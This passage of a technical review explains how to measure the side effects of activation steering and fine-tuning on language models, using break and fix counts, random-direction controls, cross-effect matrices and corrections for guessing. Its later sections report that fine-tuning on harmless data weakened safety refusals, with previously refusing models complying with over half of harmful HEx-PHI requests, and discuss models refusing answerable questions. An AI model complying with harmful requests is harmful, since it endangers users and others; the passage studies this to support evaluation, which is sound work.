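DiffMean, the simplest kind of steering, steers along the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept. The tailored prompt beats it in every column. A-PSR, which steers at every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token, expressed the concept more clearly than the tailored prompt but lost more relevance and fluency. Prompting therefore didn't beat every steering method, even though none beat it, and someone who needs the concept to be very prominent might reasonably choose A-PSR.

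The task also favours prompting, because a model that follows instructions well can easily mention a concept when told to. The results are weaker evidence about behaviours that are hard to produce with an instruction.

The curves also depend on the language of the requests. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish with the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods they could compare lost more relevance than in English. DiffMean's gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. A developer who chose the steering strength using English requests would underestimate the damage for users who write in other languages.

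### Adding up side effects

Yang and colleagues had to combine eleven side effects into one number to draw one curve per method. They expressed each change as a share of the metric's range, counted improvements as negative damage, and took the plain average. A-PSR scored 0.12 on the larger model, meaning the eleven metrics got worse by an average of 12 percentage points. But the same score could come from a 12-point loss on every metric or from a 66-point loss on two and no change on the other nine.

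Improvements can also cancel damage in the average. If steering lowered a model's mathematics score by 20 points and raised its truthfulness score by 20, the average would not change. This can happen in practice, since some weak steering vectors improved the model's MMLU score. Each test score is itself an average, in which newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones, so the curve can hide damage both within a test and across tests.

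Equal weights are also questionable. If a model began to comply with an extra 33% of harmful requests, the combined score would rise by only 0.03. Methods that did well on most metrics also didn't reliably do well on refusals of harmless requests, where the ranking of methods correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings.

Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights to check whether their verdict depended on equal weights. When every set was equally likely, at least 99.8% of draws left no other method that beat the tailored prompt on both benefit and damage. That share was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one when the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics.

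The verdict therefore depends little on the choice of weights, but all of those weightings allowed improvements to offset damage. An evaluator who objects to that could average only the deteriorations, or limit how much each metric may worsen and choose the method with the largest benefit among those that stay within every limit. The second option suits a developer who would not accept more harmful answers in exchange for any gain in fluency.

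### From one wrong answer to another

None of these averages shows what happened to individual answers. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) followed individual decisions by models that can use tools. Before acting on a request, the model has to choose whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline.

The method steers only some decisions. A simple classifier, called a *router*, uses the model's activations to check for signs of a particular mistake, such as calling a tool when the model should decline. If the router's confidence is high enough, the software runs the request again with the steering vector for that mistake added. Otherwise, it keeps the original decision.

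A steered decision among four possible actions can have five outcomes. These are the results for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the 293 test requests where the router triggered steering.

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Same wrong action | 47 |
| Wrong | Right action (fix) | 107 |
| Wrong | Different wrong action | 46 |
| Right | Right action | 41 |
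| Right | Wrong action (break) | 52 |

The net gain of 55 raised the number of right decisions from 264 to 319 out of 548 test requests. A report of accuracy alone would show an improvement from 48% to 58%.

The same change of action can be a fix, a break or neither. Suppose steering makes the model ask a question instead of searching for flights. If the user forgot to give a departure city, the change is a fix, because the model would otherwise have invented one. If the request was complete, the change is a break. If no available tool could have handled the request, the change is neither, because the model should have declined and both actions are mistakes.

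Li and Li measure this last problem with the *target-hit rate*. Of the errors where steering changed the action, it is the share that ended at the right one:

target-hit rate = fixes / (fixes + switches to another wrong action)

For Phi-3.5-mini, the rate is 107/153, or 70%. With only two possible actions, the rate is always 100%, because a model that switches from the wrong action can only switch to the right one. The measure is therefore useful only when there are at least three possible actions.

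Accuracy doesn't change when a model switches from one wrong action to another, but the switch may matter to users. An unnecessary question wastes a few seconds, while a tool call with invented details could book the wrong flight. The target-hit rate counts every wrong action as equally bad, so it falls when a model switches from a harmful mistake to a harmless one, even though the user is better off.

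Two methods can have almost the same net gain but different target-hit rates. On another model, Qwen3-8B, Li and Li compared steering with a simpler method that adds a fixed amount to the score of an action. Steering had a net gain of 40 and a target-hit rate of 73%, compared with 39 and 64% for the simpler method. Steering changed 14 errors into different wrong actions and the simpler method changed 21, but a paired test gave a p-value of 0.19, so the difference may be due to chance.

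### Damage to the answers that steering touches

On Phi-3.5-mini, steering broke 52 of the 264 decisions that were already correct, or 20%. But the router selected only 93 of those decisions for steering, and a decision that isn't steered cannot break. The break rate among the steered decisions was 56%.

The gap between the two rates grows as the router becomes more selective. Suppose steering touched only 50 of the 350 right answers in the running example and still broke 25. The break rate would still be 7.1%, but half of the touched answers would have broken.

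The break rate over all right decisions describes the loss on this set of requests, while the rate over touched decisions helps predict what would happen with different requests. If a new group of users wrote in a way that triggered the router on twice as many right decisions, the number of breaks would probably double.

A stricter router would not have solved the problem on Phi-3.5-mini. Even when Li and Li required a router confidence of 0.9, steering broke more than half of the correct decisions that triggered it. The router's confidence was about the same for the decisions steering broke as for those it left correct.

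The damage also varied from run to run. Five runs used different random seeds, and three of them also used newly chosen settings. Across the five, the number of breaks ranged from 16 to 52 while the net gain stayed between 53 and 67, so a developer who tracked only the net gain would have considered the method consistent. Another run with the original code, seed and settings steered 243 decisions instead of 293 and broke 44, for reasons Li and Li could not establish.

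Using a router limits how many right decisions steering touches. On Qwen3-8B, steering with a router touched only six right decisions and broke none. Without the router, it touched 176 and broke 29, and the net gain for the targeted mistake fell from 38 to 13. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the router also broke more right decisions, but the net gain rose from 79 to 94.

### No breaks among six decisions

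A selective router leaves little evidence about what steering does to right answers. On Qwen3-8B, it touched only six and broke none. If the true break rate for touched decisions were 39%, all six would still survive about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). The upper 95% limit on the rate is therefore 39%, so finding no breaks is almost uninformative.

| Model | Fixes | Switches to another wrong action | Target-hit rate | Breaks among touched decisions | Upper 95% limit |
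|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 107 | 46 | 70% | 52 of 93 | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 14 | 73% | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 27 | 58% | 1 of 50 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 10 | 63% | 1 of 11 | 36% |

For the last three models, the fixes and switches cover only the mistake of calling a tool when the model should decline. One passage in the paper gives Qwen3-4B's break rate for touched decisions as 5.7%, but the rate calculated from the counts is 2%.

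Meeting a 5% tolerance requires at least 59 touched right decisions, even if none of them break. None of the three models at the bottom of the table had that many. Li and Li accept that reanalysing the data cannot fix this. They would need a larger test or a router that touches more right decisions.

Before opening the test data for these three models, the researchers fixed ten conditions and would certify a repair only if it met all of them. Two of the conditions were that the target-hit rate exceed 50% and that the lower end of its confidence interval do so too. Qwen3-8B passed, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B failed because their intervals extended below 50%.

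This rule helps compare the two Qwen models, which accuracy could not separate because their net gains over all test requests were 40 and 39. Qwen3-4B's target-hit rate was 58%, with an interval of 46% to 70%, so the true rate could be below half, meaning that most of the changed errors would end at another wrong action. If the true rate is 58%, an evaluator needs about 245 changed errors to show that it is above half, and the test had 64. If the true rate is 73%, about 30 are enough.

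A refusal under this rule means the evidence is too weak to certify the steering, which may still work. The certificate for Qwen3-8B is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits breaks to 5% of all right decisions, most of which the steering never touched. One of the ten conditions was impossible to fail, because it uses a bootstrap interval, and resampling a sample with no breaks can never produce one. Li and Li point out both problems. They would have certified none of the three models if the rule had applied only to touched decisions.

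### Would any push have done the same?

In this study, a frozen control showed no flips because the models' scores for the four actions were the same on every run. Steering also needs a second control, because any large enough disturbance will change some decisions, and some of those changes will correct mistakes.

Li and Li therefore replaced the steering vector with random directions of the same strength and kept the same router. The table shows the net gains for three models.

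| Model | Real direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55 | 14, from one direction |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79 | 25 on average and 50 at most, from ten directions |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 29 on average, from 20 directions |

On Mistral-7B, 17 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the steering vector. Reporting only the gain of 12 would have credited the vector with an effect that most random directions could also produce.

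Even random directions help, probably because the router selects mostly wrong decisions, which tend to have smaller margins.

On Phi-3.5-mini, Li and Li tried several other controls. Reversing the real direction gave a net gain of 14, the same as using a random direction, and applying the real direction at a different layer gave a net gain of 3. Using the vector for one kind of mistake on another kind gave a net loss of 17.

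The real direction beat all 59 random directions on each of the three models considered for certification. The number 59 was chosen to limit computation and has no connection with the 59 unbroken answers needed for a 5% tolerance. If the real direction were no better than the random ones, it would rank first out of 60 once in 60 times, so the p-value for each model is 1/60, or 0.017. This is the smallest value the test can give with 59 random directions, however large the advantage, so the size of the difference also matters. On Qwen3-8B, the real direction fixed 38 errors of the targeted kind, and the best random direction fixed 8.

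Random directions are a fairly weak control because activation space has thousands of dimensions, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions that carry meaning. Yang and colleagues used a control that may be stronger. They shuffled the labels on the training examples and then computed a steering vector as usual, so it still reflected how real texts differ. This vector raised concept expression by at most 0.03 out of 2 in English tests on 50 concepts.

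If a steering direction beats a random one, the choice of direction matters, but the damage may still be unacceptable. On Phi-3.5-mini, the real direction beat a random one and still broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to.

### Steering more often

If steering does too little, a developer may want to apply it more often. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested more frequent steering in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a very small model with three million parameters that they trained from scratch to play an arithmetic game. The model combines up to six numbers to reach a target and can go back when it reaches a dead end.

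They first tested whether a simple classifier could predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be right. By the end of a solution, the classifier could distinguish right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of about 0.94. They then used three steering vectors: the classifier's direction, the difference between average activations in right and wrong solutions, and a vector optimised directly to make right answers more likely.

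None of the interventions reliably helped. In a comparison on 256 problems, the best result was five answers fixed and three broken, followed by five fixed and four broken. Steering all 22 of the model's attention heads along the classifier's direction fixed three answers and broke seven, but that difference has a p-value of 0.34 under McNemar's test, so it doesn't show harm either.

Nwadike and colleagues then varied how often they steered on 512 problems. They steered only before the first calculation, before every calculation, or before every calculation and after each new or restored set of numbers. More frequent steering changed more answers, but it mainly added breaks. The largest increases came from steering at several kinds of position. Changing the vector's strength did not make the results more reliable.

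A classifier's ability to recognise a mistake is thus a poor guide to whether steering can correct it. Li and Li found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier recognised one kind of mistake about equally well at layers 16 to 22, but the net gain from steering was 13 at layer 16 and 46 at layer 20.

### A matrix of side effects

All of these studies chose in advance which side effects to measure. Ong and colleagues instead listed 67 behaviours, from conciseness and empathy to refusing harmful requests, and measured how steering each one affected all the others. They recorded the results in a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour. They built one matrix each for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

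To fill in one cell, such as the effect of steering towards thoroughness on how openly the model admits uncertainty, they followed these steps:

1. Find the widest range of strengths at which the steered text does not degenerate.
2. Steer towards thoroughness at five evenly spaced strengths in that range, with 96 prompts and four answers per prompt at each strength.
3. Have a judge model score each answer for admitting uncertainty, usually from 1 to 4.
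4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases, and record its slope.
5. Average the 96 slopes, and divide the average by its standard error to test whether it differs from zero.

Each matrix has more than 3,000 cells to test, so the paper applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. It tested only the rows where steering reliably changed the intended behaviour, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

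| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each size is the total change in the judge's score over the full range of strengths. Most were small, but steering Gemma 3 4B towards clear explanations of policy raised its score for taking initiative by 1.09 points. In a small check, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

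The side effects are less varied than their number suggests. A single pattern, which runs from terse answers to ones with more initiative, examples and explanation, accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. A developer who sees 30 side effects from one vector may mostly be seeing one change in style. Ong and colleagues found that answer length alone accounted for at most 19% of the variation.

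A straight line can miss damage. The strengths run from negative, which suppresses the steered behaviour, to positive, which encourages it. If a model became less accurate in both directions, the slope could be close to zero and the cell would show no side effect. Averaging over prompts can also cancel opposite changes. Because Ong and colleagues excluded strengths that made the text degenerate, the matrix also leaves out the most obvious damage.

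The scores also depend on the judge. A second judge model from another company ranked the answers it checked in nearly the same order as the first, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers compared the first judge with human judgment, by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours, the judge met the planned standard of agreement on only four of them.

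A significant cell in the matrix shows that behaviour changed, but the change isn't necessarily damage. Users may welcome more examples from a tutor but find them annoying in a search engine. To test for damage with the matrix, a developer has to decide which columns should stay the same and how much change to tolerate in each.

### Predicting side effects

Measuring the matrix took about 128,000 answers per model, so a way to predict side effects with less computation would be valuable. A common shortcut is to compare two steering vectors by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if opposite. If a new vector is nearly perpendicular to the one for refusing harmful requests, a developer might conclude that it won't affect refusals.

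Ong and colleagues show why cosine similarity between steering vectors can't predict side effects in general. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the behaviour pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so for these pairs it predicts the same sign for both effects and gets one wrong.

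Cosine similarity predicted little of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit: 6% on Gemma 3 4B, 1% on Gemma 3 12B and 19% on Qwen. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%. In a smaller test on Gemma 3 4B, similarity to the refusal vector correlated with the measured effect on refusals at between 0.01 and 0.24. With only 26 steered behaviours, even 0.24 could easily be chance, so low similarity to the refusal vector is no evidence that steering is safe.

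Another proposed forecast needs only ordinary, unsteered text. It estimates how a push at one layer changes by the time it reaches a later layer, then compares the result with the activations that go with each behaviour. Its predicted ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.27 to 0.39 on average, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity.

The forecast's advantage is less clear for the direction of an effect. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68–78% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction was right 50–58% of the time. Cosine similarity was right 66–75% of the time on its own top 10%, and the difference between it and the forecast could be chance.

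A simpler rule was better than either method at finding the largest side effects. It ranks behaviours by how much they changed, on average, when Ong and colleagues steered other behaviours. Of the first five behaviours on this list, between 42% and 54% had side effects in the largest tenth, compared with 25–34% for the forecast. A developer can use the rule only after measuring a number of steering vectors on the same model. The rule also does not predict whether a new vector will strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

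## Measuring what fine-tuning breaks

Fine-tuning changes the weights a model uses for every request, whereas a developer can switch steering off for some requests. There is also no list of the answers that fine-tuning is supposed to change. A company that trains a model on medical questions wants better medical answers and hopes everything else stays the same. To check whether it does, an evaluator has to test skills that were not part of the training and compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, question by question.

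In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Cho, Chunara and Behrouz trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on science, arithmetic and two kinds of common sense. Average accuracy on these four tests rose by 0.05 percentage points, because training changed 3.61% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.56% from right to wrong.

They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to classify a text's stance, and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The last two columns are averages over the four tests the model was not trained on.

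| Learning rate (smallest = 1) | Gain on the new task | Change in accuracy | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12.0 points | −0.1 points | 3.0% |
| 3 | +3.3 | −0.7 | 5.4% |
| 10 | +10.5 | −2.0 | 10.4% |
| 30 | +9.7 | −3.0 | 17.8% |
| 100 | −2.1 | −28.0 | 67.1% |

At a learning rate of 30, accuracy on the untrained tests fell by only three points, although nearly 18% of the previously right answers became wrong. The smallest learning rate produced the largest gain and broke the fewest right answers.

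Testing only the finished model can also miss damage. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) worked with Janus-Pro-7B, which both answers questions about images and generates them. They trained one adapter on Welsh text, then on anime-style pictures, then on medical text.

| Latest training | Welsh perplexity | English perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
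|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 13.7 | 48.1% |
| Welsh text | 9.6 | 12.2 | 47.7% |
| Anime pictures | 4,634 | 229.8 | 47.2% |
| Medical text | 40.8 | 12.1 | 47.7% |

After the Welsh training alone, the untrained skills showed no measurable loss. Training on pictures then badly damaged the model's predictions of ordinary English, though its MMLU score barely changed. By the end, the English predictions had recovered and only the Welsh score still showed damage. An evaluator therefore needs to test after every stage and keep testing the skills taught in earlier stages.

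Colasurdo and colleagues attribute the damage to the training objective, which did not limit changes to the model's text output while it learned to draw. A penalty on such changes protected the skills they had never trained, but did not preserve the model's Welsh.

### Correcting for guesses

Many tests of a model's knowledge are multiple-choice, so some breaks are only lucky guesses that failed the next time. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many from the two accuracies and the number of options, *k*:

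1. Assume that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess.
2. A guess fails *k* − 1 times for each time it succeeds. The share of lucky guesses is therefore (1 − accuracy) / (*k* − 1).
3. A chance break is a lucky guess before training followed by a wrong answer after it. Treating these as independent gives:

chance breaks = (1 − accuracy before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

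4. Subtract this from the original NFR (breaks over all questions). If the result is negative, use zero.

Suppose the running example is a four-option test. The 150 wrong answers imply 50 lucky guesses, or 10% of the questions. Multiplying that 10% by the later error rate of 27% gives a correction of 2.7%, which lowers the NFR from 5% to 2.3%, or from 25 breaks to about 12. The correction for fixes is also 2.7%, which lowers them from 8% to 5.3%, so the net gain is still three points.

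A model can lose only what it knew. Subtracting the lucky guesses from the accuracy gives a *ceiling* on forgetting:

ceiling = (*k* × accuracy − 1) / (*k* − 1)

For the running example the ceiling is 60%, so the corrected breaks amount to 3.8% of what the model could lose. Colasurdo and colleagues use the ceiling to show how little of a low score can be lost. Janus-Pro's MMLU accuracy of about 49% has a ceiling of 32.3%. When they trained on medical text first and pictures second, MMLU accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.0%, a loss of about four points but 18% of the ceiling.

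The correction matters most when a model is close to guessing. In one of Cho and colleagues' pilot runs, training broke 51% of the right answers on WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense. The model had scored only 54.3% before training, and pure guessing would break half of the right answers. The correction lowers the NFR from 27.5% to 5.3%, and the ceiling for the corrected figure is 8.6%.

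In Harmon and colleagues' example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with breaks on 10% of the questions. They mistakenly give the corrected figure as about 6%, but the formula gives 8%. Lucky guesses are 0.20/3, or 6.7%, and multiplying that by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, which is subtracted from the original 10%.

### What the correction leaves in

The formula can count forgetting even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the model in the running example knows 300 answers and makes a new guess on each of the other 200 questions in every run. It guesses about 50 of those right in the first run, then gets three quarters of those 50 wrong in the second. That makes 37.5 false breaks, or 7.5% of the questions. The formula subtracts only 10% × 30%, or 3%, and counts the remaining 4.5% as forgetting.

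The problem is the last factor, the overall error rate. It is 30% because the model knows most of the answers, but the model fails 75% of the time on questions it doesn't know. For a model whose knowledge hasn't changed, the expected share of chance breaks is (1 − accuracy) / *k*. In Harmon and colleagues' illustration, that share would be 5% instead of 2%, and half of the apparent forgetting would disappear.

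The formula can also subtract too much. A model that repeats the same guess every time, as it may under greedy decoding, produces no breaks by chance. The running example has 25 breaks, fewer than the 37.5 expected from fresh guesses, so its model must repeat some of its guesses.

Models also don't guess evenly. If the model could always narrow an unknown question down to two options, its 150 wrong answers would imply 150 lucky guesses instead of 50, and an unchanged model would break about 75 answers.

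The correction also doesn't account for slips on questions that the model usually gets right. Harmon and colleagues had the models reason before answering and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so there could be many slips. A frozen control would measure them. The closest substitute in their results is INTELLECT-2, which they suspect was barely changed by its training. After the correction, it still had breaks on 1.3% of the questions and fixes on 1.4%. Weaker models would probably show higher rates even if training changed nothing, because they guess on more questions.

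### Forgetting by training stage

Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to about 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks with nearly 100 subdivisions. A *base model* has only learned to continue text, while an *instruction-tuned model* has also learned to follow requests. The ranges are for corrected breaks and fixes, as shares of all questions.

| Training | Models | Breaks | Fixes |
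|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | 5 | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training, from a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| The same, with much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

More pretraining on code or mathematics caused more breaks than fixes in all five models. Reasoning training on a small dataset caused more fixes than breaks in all five models trained this way. With large datasets, results varied, with INTELLECT-2 at one end of the range and OpenMath2 at the other. OpenMath2 lost 28.8% out of a possible 54.5%, more than half of its earlier knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained these differences, though models trained on a broad mix of subjects seemed to do better than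 those trained mainly on code. Averaging the weights of the old and new models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

Larger models generally forgot less, and the difference is clearer when losses are measured against each model's ceiling. Instruction tuning broke 8.5% of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5's answers and 6.7% of the 32-billion version's. As shares of their ceilings, these losses were 17% and 9%.

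The results by subject need more caution. Instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B fixed 19.3% of the answers in mathematics and broke 25.3% of those in "culture". But the culture group has only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations. Harmon and colleagues also put tests in the same group if they showed similar patterns of forgetting, which may make the groups look more distinct than the subjects are.

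They conclude that ordinary training pipelines cause much less forgetting than earlier research on learning tasks in sequence suggested. The noise left in their figures mostly supports this, since the true losses are probably smaller than the measured ones.

### Answers that come and go during training

Comparing only the first and last models misses answers that the model learned and then lost during training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for these answers in *checkpoints*, the versions of a model that developers save during training. They trained each of three Qwen 2.5 models in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of worked solutions, and saved eight checkpoints per run. They then counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the last one got wrong.

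| Test | Right at the end | Right earlier, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 11.0–43.9% | 15.0–19.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 36.2–79.8% | 6.4–29.8% |
| GPQA (science, four options) | 13.1–33.8% | 38.9–56.1% |

Li and colleagues write that the average was as high as 25% of the questions, but the averages for their six runs range from 20.5% to 32.3%. In their abstract, they also describe the individual figures as shares of the final errors, although they define them as shares of all questions.

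Guessing could explain most of the GPQA result. A model that guessed anew at random at each of eight checkpoints would get 65% of the questions right at least once in the first seven and wrong at the last, which is a higher share than in any of the six runs. The mathematics tests are harder to guess on, but uncertain answers also inflate their counts of forgotten problems. A problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving at every checkpoint has almost a 50% chance of counting as forgotten. A fair control would test one unchanged model eight times, because extra measurements also raised the number of false breaks in Xu and colleagues' self-training study.

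Li and colleagues have better evidence that some of the loss was real. They drew 64 answers to each problem, either all from the last checkpoint or spread evenly over all eight. Spreading them raised the share of problems with at least one right answer by more than 19 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 4 points on the 2025 one. Both methods used the same number of attempts, so luck in a single answer can't explain the difference. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems.

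Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, explain how reinforcement learning can cause such losses. The model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the right attempts over the wrong ones. Once the model gets a problem right every time, there are no wrong attempts to compare with, so that problem stops influencing the training. Training on the other problems continues to change the weights, and the model may get worse at the one it had mastered.

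In one run, Qin and colleagues reviewed mastered problems 1,275 times, and in 269 of these reviews (21%) the model got at least one attempt wrong. A single right-or-wrong mark would often miss such a partial loss.

The 21% figure doesn't establish forgetting, though. With eight attempts per review, as is usual in the study, a problem that the model solves at a constant rate of 97% has a 78% chance of counting as mastered and then a 22% chance of at least one wrong attempt at its next review. The records also come from a run of Qin and colleagues' own review method, which trains the model again on each reviewed problem and returns failed problems to the queue. The training probably reduced the losses, while the repeat reviews counted unstable problems more than once.

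In a second experiment, Qin and colleagues started from one checkpoint and had the model review the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 training steps. As the delay grew, the share of problems the model still solved in all 16 attempts fell further below the share with immediate review. This gap combines the harm of waiting with the benefit of extra practice, but luck in selecting the problems can't have caused it.

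### Summarizing damage over several skills

As with the side effects of steering, an average over several skills can hide a loss in one of them. Cho and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by mixing the new training data with practice questions that the original model had written about other tasks. For all three sizes of Qwen3, average accuracy on the four untrained tests rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points, but accuracy fell on at least one of the tests, by as much as 1.0 point. Reporting the largest drop alongside the average makes such losses visible.

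With several training runs, there are two ways to calculate the worst change, and they can give different answers. Here is an invented example, in percentage points.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Common sense | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Worst skill in the run | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The *minimum of the averages* is −5, and the *average of the minimums* is −10. The minimum of the averages shows whether a training method tends to damage a particular skill. The average of the minimums shows how large a loss to expect in a single trained model's worst-affected skill, which is more useful to a developer who will release one model. It is never higher than the minimum of the averages, because the worst skill in each run does at least as badly as any other. Cho and colleagues use the minimum of the averages in some experiments and the average of the minimums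 in others, and warn that the average of the minimums can't be calculated from the average for each skill.

The worst change across several tests tends to be negative even when fine-tuning has no net effect on accuracy. In the experiment with 256 medical questions, about 7% of the answers flipped on tests of 512 questions each. If breaks and fixes had been equally likely, the change on each test would have had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the worst of the four changes would have averaged about −1.2. The measured average was only slightly worse, at −1.56. The expected minimum falls as tests are added, so an evaluator should compare the measured minimum with that of a control that had the same number of tests.

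Which method looks safer may also depend on whether we measure accuracy or break rate. When Cho and colleagues replaced some of the medical questions with practice on one randomly chosen task, the worst accuracy change went from −1.56 to −1.76 points, but the average break rate fell from 5.7% to 5.0%. They left one of the four tests out of the break rate because the original model had too few right answers on it.

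### Lost knowledge or lost access

When fine-tuning breaks an answer, the model may still have the knowledge but no longer produce it in response to that prompt, or it may give the answer in a form that the grader can't read. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code answered a question about an American president and then continued with program code. Forgetting looked severe when they gave these models the same instructions as a chat model, but much less of it remained when the prompt included a few worked examples.

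Formatting failures can account for much of a drop in accuracy. In the pilot run where Cho and colleagues' model seemed to forget WinoGrande, accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell from 78.3% to 19.5%, or 301 fewer correct answers out of 512. Responses without a readable final answer rose from 92 to 303, and those 211 extra failures could explain up to 70% of the drop.

One check is to compare only the answers in the requested format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek-reasoning Qwen model scored 83.3% on mathematics, against 92.9% for the original model. When they counted only answers with the requested final line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. This comparison could be too generous, because a model may leave out the line more often on problems it tends to get wrong. Their other check, asking the questions again in a simpler format, avoids that bias.

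Another check is whether a lost skill returns after training on something else. Colasurdo and colleagues trained a model on medical text, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 12.8 to 8.7. Training on pictures then raised it to 13,513. A final round of training on Welsh, with no more medical text, brought it back down to 10.9. Welsh training alone had lowered it only to 12.1, so some of the medical learning probably survived the training on pictures.

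Which of these counts as damage depends on the claim. If a customer's prompt no longer works, the answer is broken for that customer even if the model retains the knowledge. A researcher who claims that training erased knowledge has to show that other prompts and formats can't recover it.

### When a refusal replaces an answer

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse requests, or to stop refusing them. Refusal is right for some requests and wrong for others, so the evaluator has to decide before the test which ones the model should refuse.

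| Item | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | Right answer | Declines | Break |
| Answerable question | Wrong answer | Declines | Still not right, but often less harmful |
| Unanswerable question | Makes up an answer | Declines | Fix |
| Unanswerable question | Declines | Makes up an answer | Break |
| Harmful request | Refuses | Complies | Break |

Refusals are worth recording separately from wrong answers, even where both count as breaks. If 15 of the 25 breaks in the running example were refusals, those 15 users would at least know to look elsewhere.

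*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* counts the correct answers a model loses when it learns to decline questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers multiple-choice questions about images and can decline by choosing "none of the above". Initial training to improve its answers gained 57 correct answers and lost 29. The paper then compares ways of teaching the model to decline, using 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

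| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Breaks | Fixes | Recent gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – | – | 57 of 57 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.5% | 140 | 33 | 23 of 57 |
| Filter, no breaks allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 | 57 of 57 |
| Filter, 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 | 55 of 57 |

The table includes breaks and fixes for answerable questions only. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on these questions by 1.9 points, but it broke 60% of the recently gained correct answers, compared with about 2% of the other correct answers. The recent gains were probably low-margin answers, and some may have been lucky, so they would be the first to flip. A team that trains a model in several stages should track each stage's gains separately.

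The filter doesn't change the model's weights. A simple classifier scores how answerable each question looks, and the filter replaces the model's answer with "none of the above" if the score is below a threshold. The paper uses separate questions to set the threshold, at the highest value that keeps the number of broken right answers within the chosen share of all answerable questions. With the classifier's default threshold, the filter declined 92.2% of the unanswerable questions and broke 298 right answers. The filter can't fix wrong answers to answerable questions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning fixed 33.

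Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals that developers want to keep, even when the training data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested models that had refused every request in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the models complied with more than 52% of the requests. This happened even with the 100 examples that should have conflicted least with the models' safety training. Since the models had originally refused every request, each harmful answer counts as a break, so the break rate is also above 52%.

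Other studies found effects of different sizes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that ordinary harmless data weakened refusals only modestly in the models they tested. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which standard instruction data reduced safety, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the effect in models that process sound. The test is therefore needed even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. It also needs to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

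## Regression suites for model behaviour

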